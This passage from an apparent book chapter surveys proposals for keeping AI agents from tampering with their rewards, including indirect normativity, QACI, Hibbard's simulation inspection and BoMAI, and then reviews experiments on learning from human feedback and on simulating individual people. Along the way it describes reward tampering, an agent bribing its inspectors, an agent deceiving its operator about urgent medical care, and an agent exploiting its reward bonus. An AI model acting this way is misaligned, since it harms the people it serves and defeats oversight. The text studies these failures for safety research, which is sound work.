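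The main assumption is that B and C agree whenever nobody has tampered with the signal. Designers could try to infer C from the agent's predictions in a few states they know to be safe. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation, which had ten utility functions and seven possible rewards. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to infer C reliably for a realistic agent, and how much harm small mismatches between B and C would do.

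The condition is also very strict. It forbids any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of a power surge that jams the sensor at 1, and nearly every real-world action carries some such risk. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold only on average, but they don't prove that this would work. The condition doesn't guarantee an intact sensor either. The chess program is allowed to keep the game undecided with its sensor jammed at 0, because both utility functions predict a 0 there.

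The most important limit is that the agent acts only once and receives its reward afterward, so nothing it learns can improve a choice. Learning matters only over a sequence of actions, and Everitt and Hutter left that case for future work.

### A person who deliberates for a very long time

Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal, indirect normativity, defines utility as the output of a person who deliberates in a hypothetical, very long process. Nobody carries out the process, so the agent has to estimate what the person would conclude. The agent can't tamper with the person's answer because the answer never exists as a physical event.

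The definition is indirect because it specifies how to find the values without stating them. *Superintelligence 21* compares an agent that learns values to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. That person has a definite aim and can act on a best guess while finding out more.

In Christiano's design, the agent estimates what an imagined Ann, described as she was before the agent started, would decide after a thousand years of thought. The answer is a mathematical fact, like a very distant digit of pi, so the agent can get better at estimating it but can't change it. Drugging the real Ann would have no effect on the answer.

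The imagined Ann also produces a whole utility function, whereas Hibbard's model humans rate one future at a time after a brief look. Hibbard doubts that people can write down their values, but his evidence comes from people who had only seconds or minutes. With enough time, Ann could study philosophy, test her rules on difficult cases and start again when they failed.

Long deliberation is also risky, however. If each year brings a one-in-a-million chance that she adopts an obsession she will never give up, the chance that this happens within a million years is 63%. Even if she stays sane, she may end up with values that the real Ann would find repellent, and the definition doesn't distinguish moral progress from drift. The design's main assumption is that her deliberation leads to good values.

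The definition must also pick out the right person. If it does so by taking the shortest program that reproduces a record of her behavior, that program can go wrong in new situations, just as λ(h_m) can. Such a mistake distorts the ratings of some futures in Hibbard's design, but here it could replace the entire utility function.

### A different question for a real person

In 2022 and 2023, Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal developed a related design called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). It starts from a real exchange in which someone received a question, worked on it for a set period and recorded an answer. The formal definition locates this exchange in a mathematical description of the world, replaces the question with another, and determines what the answer would have been.

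This resembles telling the agent to maximize whatever reward would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The real exchange ends before the AI starts, and the altered one never happens, so the AI can't influence either.

The answer determines a score between 0 and 1 for each action the AI could take. Hibbard's agent scores futures and then looks for actions that lead to them. Leake's AI receives only a mathematical expression that scores actions, and its only task is to find a high-scoring one. The expression takes no input from the world, so its true value is fixed in advance.

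The AI acts once and then halts. The action could be a single computer command, and Leake expects that it would almost certainly build and start a better AI. Because the first AI acts only once, its designers don't have to specify how it should update its beliefs and plan a series of actions, but nobody can correct it after seeing what it does.

Leake separates the problem of writing a mathematical expression that specifies the right thing from the problem of building an AI that is good at finding solutions. Calculating the expression exactly would require simulating the history of the universe, so the AI must make good guesses about the result. Leake argues that this is more feasible than it sounds, because people also make reasonable guesses about questions whose exact answers would take that much computation.

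The central assumption is that the definition points to the right exchange. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.6 to the real exchange and 0.4 to something else among its possible worlds that happens to match the record.

| Action | Score from the real person | Score from the false match | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

The AI chooses B, although the person would have preferred A. Its mathematics is correct, so a more capable AI would make the same choice.

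A second objection is that the AI could be dangerous while it is calculating. Its only goal is to find a high-scoring action, and Leake says it would take over the world and kill everyone for more computing power if it could. The design therefore needs a box that blocks every influence on the world except the final action. The person's answer is safe from the AI, but the person's own safety depends on the box working.

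### Inspecting simulated futures

Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* proposes a way for real people to judge an agent before anyone switches it on. As in his two-stage design, an observing agent first learns a model of the environment from history. The decision support system then runs a proposed agent inside that model up to a chosen end time, and the designers examine the simulated outcome.

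The designers can move around the simulated world as in Google Earth, play it forwards and backwards, and compare several runs side by side. The system can also calculate statistics, such as people's health or wealth. The designers therefore see much more than the judge in equation 7.9, who explores only a short interval at the end of a future. For example, they could see the agent rig an election earlier in the simulation.

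Hibbard's simulations show the future that the agent expects to bring about, though he does not claim that they predict it accurately. They are useful for finding a bad utility function but less useful for finding a bad model, because the designers who inspect them rely on the same model as the agent. If the model wrongly predicts that people would enjoy a society without work, the designers will see simulated people enjoying it.

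The tested agent might try to influence its inspectors. It may infer from its model that it is in a simulation and that people will look at the results. It could then display a message offering to work for them in the real world if they altered the simulation in its favor. To guard against this, Hibbard makes the utility function refer only to the simulated world, sets it to 0 at every step after the end time, and lets nobody look at a simulation until it has finished. The agent then can't gain anything from the offer, because nobody could accept it before the end time. Hibbard calls these issues subtle and doesn't claim to have settled them completely.

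The end time also distorts the agent's behavior, because the agent stops investing in the future as the end approaches. With γ at 0.99 and a constant utility, the cutoff removes about 1% of the agent's discounted total when 460 steps remain, and 37% when 100 remain. To keep this loss to about 1% or less throughout the first 1,000 steps, designers would need to simulate about 1,460.

How much the designers can learn from the inspection depends on the utility function they are testing. An agent that maximizes company profits has no reason to make its simulated future look good to them, so they may well notice what is wrong with that future. But if they test Hibbard's acting agent, it will already have searched for futures that impress model humans. Real people who resemble those models are likely to be impressed too, and to miss the same hidden prison. The designers can also create this problem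 themselves by trying thousands of utility functions and keeping the one whose future they like best, since this is also a search for a siren world.

Hibbard thinks the greatest risk is that designers will be tempted to use a tested agent for themselves. He compares this to nuclear weapons safety, where human behavior may be the weakest link, and hopes society can learn from that experience.

### An operator in a sealed room

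Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter kept reward as the goal of their agent, BoMAI, which works in episodes. A human operator sits with it in a sealed room, gives it tasks and rewards the results. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, and if the operator leaves, it gets nothing for the rest of that episode. Its effects on the outside world come too late to increase that reward, so it has no incentive to seek power there.

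Cohen (2019) claims in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that, under certain assumptions, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human would and does not seek outside power. He suspects that the agent never seeks outside power at any point in its life, but the proof covers only the long run. A human does the agent's exploring. Cohen considers exploration driven by the agent's own curiosity unsafe, because such an agent might try killing everyone to check whether that earned a reward.

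For the argument to work, the agent must believe that the outside world can't affect its reward. Suppose that in one model the reward is the number the operator enters, and in another it is whatever the computer's memory later contains. Both models predict the same rewards as long as nobody alters the memory, so the agent can't tell them apart from ordinary experience. But under the second model, the agent could gain by getting someone outside to change the record after the episode. In the version published in 2020, the argument relies on what Cohen calls the Space Requirements Assumption. Roughly, a model that includes the outside world needs more memory than one that covers only the room, so a preference for models with small memories favors the safe one. The researchers tested this empirically, but it remains an assumption about which models a learner will find.

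The operator can still be a poor judge inside the box. Wei Dai, commenting on Cohen's post, imagined an operator who describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is "yes", the agent says "no", because she would leave if she heard the truth and the agent would lose the rest of its reward. Wei Dai also pointed out that the agent would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if it could do so within the episode.

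Christiano similarly objected that the operator gets answers that look good to her instead of answers that are good. Cohen accepted that the agent's real task is to give answers that sound plausible. He suggested a variation in which the operator reads an answer and then predicts something about the outside world. The agent gets more reward if her prediction is correct. This rewards it for informing her, though not necessarily about what she asked. If most proposed treatments fail, for example, it might tell her to predict failure every time. Cohen thought a better scoring rule could prevent this, but said he was not very confident in the details.

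Christiano also asked why someone with a model good enough for this agent wouldn't instead use it to simulate a person and give her a long time to think. He expected this approach, which is close to his own earlier proposal, to be safer and more useful. Cohen replied that his agent could begin with rough models of people that take little compute, and that it would outperform humans long before it could simulate a person accurately.

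### Where each design gets its answer

In the table, the last row is Hibbard's acting agent with the time of judging set to the present, as in equation 7.13.

| Design | Who answers | About what | When | Can the agent's actions affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner | whoever supplies what P(u \| h) counts as evidence | which utility function is correct | throughout the agent's life | yes, unless P(u \| h) discounts the agent's influence |
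| Value reinforcement learning | the person who sends the reward | the state of the world | after the agent's action | yes, but the consistency condition removes the incentive |
| Indirect normativity | an imagined person | what the utility function should be | after a very long hypothetical deliberation | no |
| QACI | a real person in an altered version of a past exchange | how to score the AI's possible actions | during the past exchange | no |
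| Decision support system | the designers | finished simulations of a proposed agent | before the agent acts in the real world | yes, through what the simulations show, though Hibbard sees no motive for it |
| BoMAI | an operator sealed in with the agent | the agent's work in the current episode | during the episode | yes, including by deceiving the operator |
| Hibbard's acting agent | model humans | predicted futures, one at a time | the present, before the future they judge | no, until an update brings in new judges |

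## Has asking people to value predicted outcomes worked in practice?

Nobody appears to have built Hibbard's agent, but researchers have tried two things it would have to do: learn a goal by showing people outcomes that have not happened, and predict how a particular person would answer a question.

### Asking about imagined behavior

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST. The method first learns from recorded behavior to predict what each action leads to. It then generates short hypothetical sequences of events, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels, and an agent plans its actions to get the highest predicted reward.

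The choice of questions matters because ordinary experience may not reveal what someone values. Reddy and colleagues use the example of a train that will hit several people unless someone diverts it toward one person. A user who wants as few deaths as possible agrees with a user who would never divert the train toward anyone when the other track is empty. They disagree only when there are people on both tracks, which rarely happens.

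The best question would be the one whose answer improves the agent most, but this is too hard to calculate. ReQueST instead searches for a trajectory x that maximizes

J(x) + w log p(x)

where p(x) is the trajectory's probability in the learned model, w determines how much realism counts, and J is one of four measures of usefulness.

| J(x) is high when... | What the user's labels can reveal |
|---|---|
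| the four networks disagree | which prediction is right |
| the predicted reward is high | bad behavior that the networks mistake for good |
| the predicted reward is low | whether the networks recognize danger |
| x is unlike earlier trajectories | how the user judges unfamiliar situations |

Showing trajectories with high predicted reward to the user guards against over-optimization, because the user can correct overrated outcomes before the agent acts on them.

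Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognizing handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a car-racing game. They compared it with two methods whose questions were limited to situations from the training environment. One method chose actions at random, while the other pursued the reward it had learned so far. The second was adapted from 2017 work by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, who trained agents on people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories.

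In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST could ask the user about any position, so it learned to recognize every unsafe one without the agent going there, and its agent never entered the trap. The agents trained by the other two methods failed 75% of the time. The early demonstrations led up and to the right, so ReQueST's networks predicted that going past the goal in the same direction would be even better, until the user corrected this by labeling that area neutral.

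The digit and navigation tasks favored ReQueST because the researchers deliberately made the test conditions different from the training conditions. When the conditions were the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. It did better in the racing game, even though the conditions there never changed, mostly because its queries covered more varied and dangerous situations. But all the tests used programs that already knew the correct labels in place of real people.

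### A test with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced these programs with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent moved through a three-dimensional arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict video of what would happen next. Contractors then spent ten hours rating 700 predicted clips. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the other 200 showed behavior with an especially high or low predicted reward.

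The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning to avoid it. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by contractors while they explored.

Another version tested whether the agent would tamper with its reward, which the environment encoded as the distance between two blocks. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and barely did the task. The ReQueST agent got its reward from the learned ratings instead, so moving the blocks wouldn't increase it. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it still bumped into the blocks when the arena was small.

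The main weakness was the quality of the predicted video. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. This made the clips harder to rate and the agent's plans less reliable. The learned model was also not accurate enough for developers to check an agent's safety by running the agent inside it, as Rahtz and colleagues had hoped they could.

The agent also found a way to exploit its reward, a small example of over-optimization. The researchers had added a bonus for eating an apple. The agent received this bonus whenever the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected it by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

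The contractors followed detailed instructions, so their ratings did not express their own values. On a scale from −10 to 10, they had to draw 2.5 for a distant apple, 10 for a very close one and −10 near the edge. The experiment therefore tested whether people can communicate a given goal by rating predicted video, not whether ratings can capture goals that people find hard to state.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The second study's images were only 96 by 72 pixels, so their blurriness is a poor guide to what current models could show people. Rahtz and colleagues left real-world tasks such as robotics to later work. Human feedback has since become a standard part of training language models, but people usually judge finished responses rather than predicted consequences.

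### How well can a model answer for one person?

ReQueST's networks only had to predict one user's labels in one game, whereas Hibbard's model humans would have to predict what a person would say about almost anything. Researchers now attempt something closer to Hibbard's proposal by giving a language model a detailed record of someone's life or opinions and telling it to answer as that person would.

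Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours and then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

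The current version of the study uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5. When the model had to predict the answer to a question, the researchers left that answer out of the information they gave it.

| Basis for predicting the person's answer | Correct on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| random guess | 35% |
| the most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| demographic facts | 60.4% |
| interview | 69.4% |
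| answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| the person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were almost no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic predictions and how consistently people gave the same answers themselves.

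Studies often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, which makes the result look more impressive. By this measure, the best simulation in the table scores about 92% (72.8/79.5), while always giving the most common answer would score 75%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites results from an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, in which the combined simulation scored 86% and demographic facts alone scored 74%.

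The simulations did worse at predicting what people would do with real money. In the economic games, the simulated choices were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people also chose closer to the option that would earn them the most money than the real people did. This matters for Hibbard's design because the environment model has to predict people's behavior as well as their ratings.

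The simulations also exaggerated how much people react to a change. In the five experiments, the effects among simulated people were typically 4.9 times as large as among real people, even when the simulations used both the interview and the survey answers. The errors were uneven, so they could put plans in the wrong order, which a uniform exaggeration would not do. In one experiment, real people showed almost no effect, while simulations based on demographic facts showed a positive effect and those based on survey answers showed a negative one.

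Several of the researchers now have a financial interest in companies that simulate people. They designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed, but revised the paper afterward.

### New questions for the same people

A stricter test is to ask people something new. An earlier project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans and used them to build "digital twins", language-model simulations of individuals. The twins predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a news article or apply for a job.

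Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between a person's answer and her twin's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the twin had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
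|---|---|---|
| nothing, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| the language model alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| all of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers about their personality, abilities and preferences were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 demographic facts, but their answers correlated better with people's real answers. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins both answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they correctly show which person feels less in control.

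The main results used GPT-4.1, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better overall. The twins' predictions seem to be weak partly because the earlier answers do not contain enough information. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, which the twins did not have, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29.

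The twins' errors were also systematic. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, the twins' answers expressed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern that targeted online advertising is intrusive. If Hibbard's model humans had the same bias, the agent would overrate futures in which machines make more of the decisions.

Park and colleagues found less distortion of this kind. Their combined simulation gave the same answer as the real person 73% of the time, and the same answer as a simulation with no information about anyone 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the uninformed language model than to the people they represented. The two studies used different models, information and measures, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the improvement. But Park and colleagues' main test used survey questions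 on subjects that people had often discussed in their interviews. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

### Matching a population and matching a person

A simulation can match a population's totals while predicting individuals' answers poorly. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would answer yes to a question and the rest would answer no. If a model predicts 60 yeses and 40 noes but assigns them to people at random, its totals are exactly right, but on average it predicts only 52% of individual answers correctly.

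Predictions of population totals can be fairly accurate without any information about individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that used no interviews or individual records. On new questions from surveys of a familiar type, about 4.5% of its answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for a method that used the national figures. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. Many of the models it tested stayed close to what is typical of the population.

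Hibbard's agent may not need its simulated people to match real individuals, because equations 7.11 and 7.15 give the same result if two people swap ratings. But equation 7.15, which applies f to each rating before taking the mean, also depends on how widely the ratings are spread, and simulated people tend to be too alike. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the real spread when the simulations used demographic facts and 87% when they used interviews and survey answers.

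If an agent's model predicts the mean rating correctly but makes the ratings too similar, the agent's decision can change. Suppose 60% of people would rate a plan 0.9 and 40% would rate it 0.1, while everyone would rate an alternative 0.5. The table shows how an agent with such a model would compare the two using f(x) = log10(1 + 9x).

| Predicted spread of ratings | Value of the divisive plan | Value of the alternative | Agent prefers |
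|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.687 | 0.740 | alternative |
| 87% of the real spread | 0.721 | 0.740 | alternative |
| 70% of the real spread | 0.751 | 0.740 | divisive plan |

Because the model reproduces only 70% of the real spread, it makes the minority look less unhappy than they are, and f fails to provide the intended protection.

The twins' average answer can also be wrong. In Peng and colleagues' studies, it differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers compare to the error from asking only about ten people. Adding more twins would not reduce this error, because they share the bias of the same language model.

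### Why surveys are a weak test

Most survey questions concern subjects that people have discussed for years, and language models learn from text that contains many of the answers. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with a survey firm, which has a commercial interest in human respondents, but Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their digital twins reproduced a well-known experiment showing that people tend to stay with a default option, but did not show this tendency in a new experiment that the language model could not have read about.

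Unfamiliar futures are also difficult because a person may have no opinion about them yet. If a pollster asks Ann about taxes, she probably already has a view, and her earlier answers may reveal it. In equation 7.9, she forms her view while exploring a future, and it may depend on which street she visits first. A model would have to predict what she notices, how it affects her and what she concludes. Highly consistent answers about religion or politics over two weeks are no evidence that her judgment of such a future would be equally stable.

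*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. This is closer to Hibbard's use of model humans than a personality test is, because the simulated people rate something that could change their lives. However, simulations that predict survey answers well may still get these ratings wrong. The ratings are also of a written plan, and people might judge the plan differently from the life it leads to.

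Surveys also measure errors on questions chosen in advance. Because of over-optimization, a model could predict the answers to those questions well on average and still be badly wrong about the plan the agent selects.

### The two parts together

Hibbard assumes that people can judge predicted outcomes and that a model can learn to predict their judgments. People have been able to judge outcomes that fit into a few seconds of video when they know what to look for. Models have predicted judgments best on familiar questions, and better for populations than for individuals. The evidence for both assumptions weakens as situations become less familiar, yet the agent's main use would be to find good futures that nobody has thought of.

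None of these experiments combined the two assumptions. ReQueST asked its users directly and did not have to predict how someone else would judge the same clip. The digital twins predicted answers to questions, but nobody let the real people explore a detailed future and then compared their ratings with the predictions.

A small version of that experiment would be feasible. Researchers could build several hundred simulated towns with unfamiliar rules about work, housing or transport, and have a model predict how each participant would rate them. The participants would then explore some towns chosen at random and others chosen for their high predicted ratings. If the predictions were accurate for the random towns but too high for the others, the model would be good enough for a survey but not for an agent that searches for the best future. Giving some participants an hour and others a week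 would also show how often a town that looks good at first has something terrible in it that takes longer to find.
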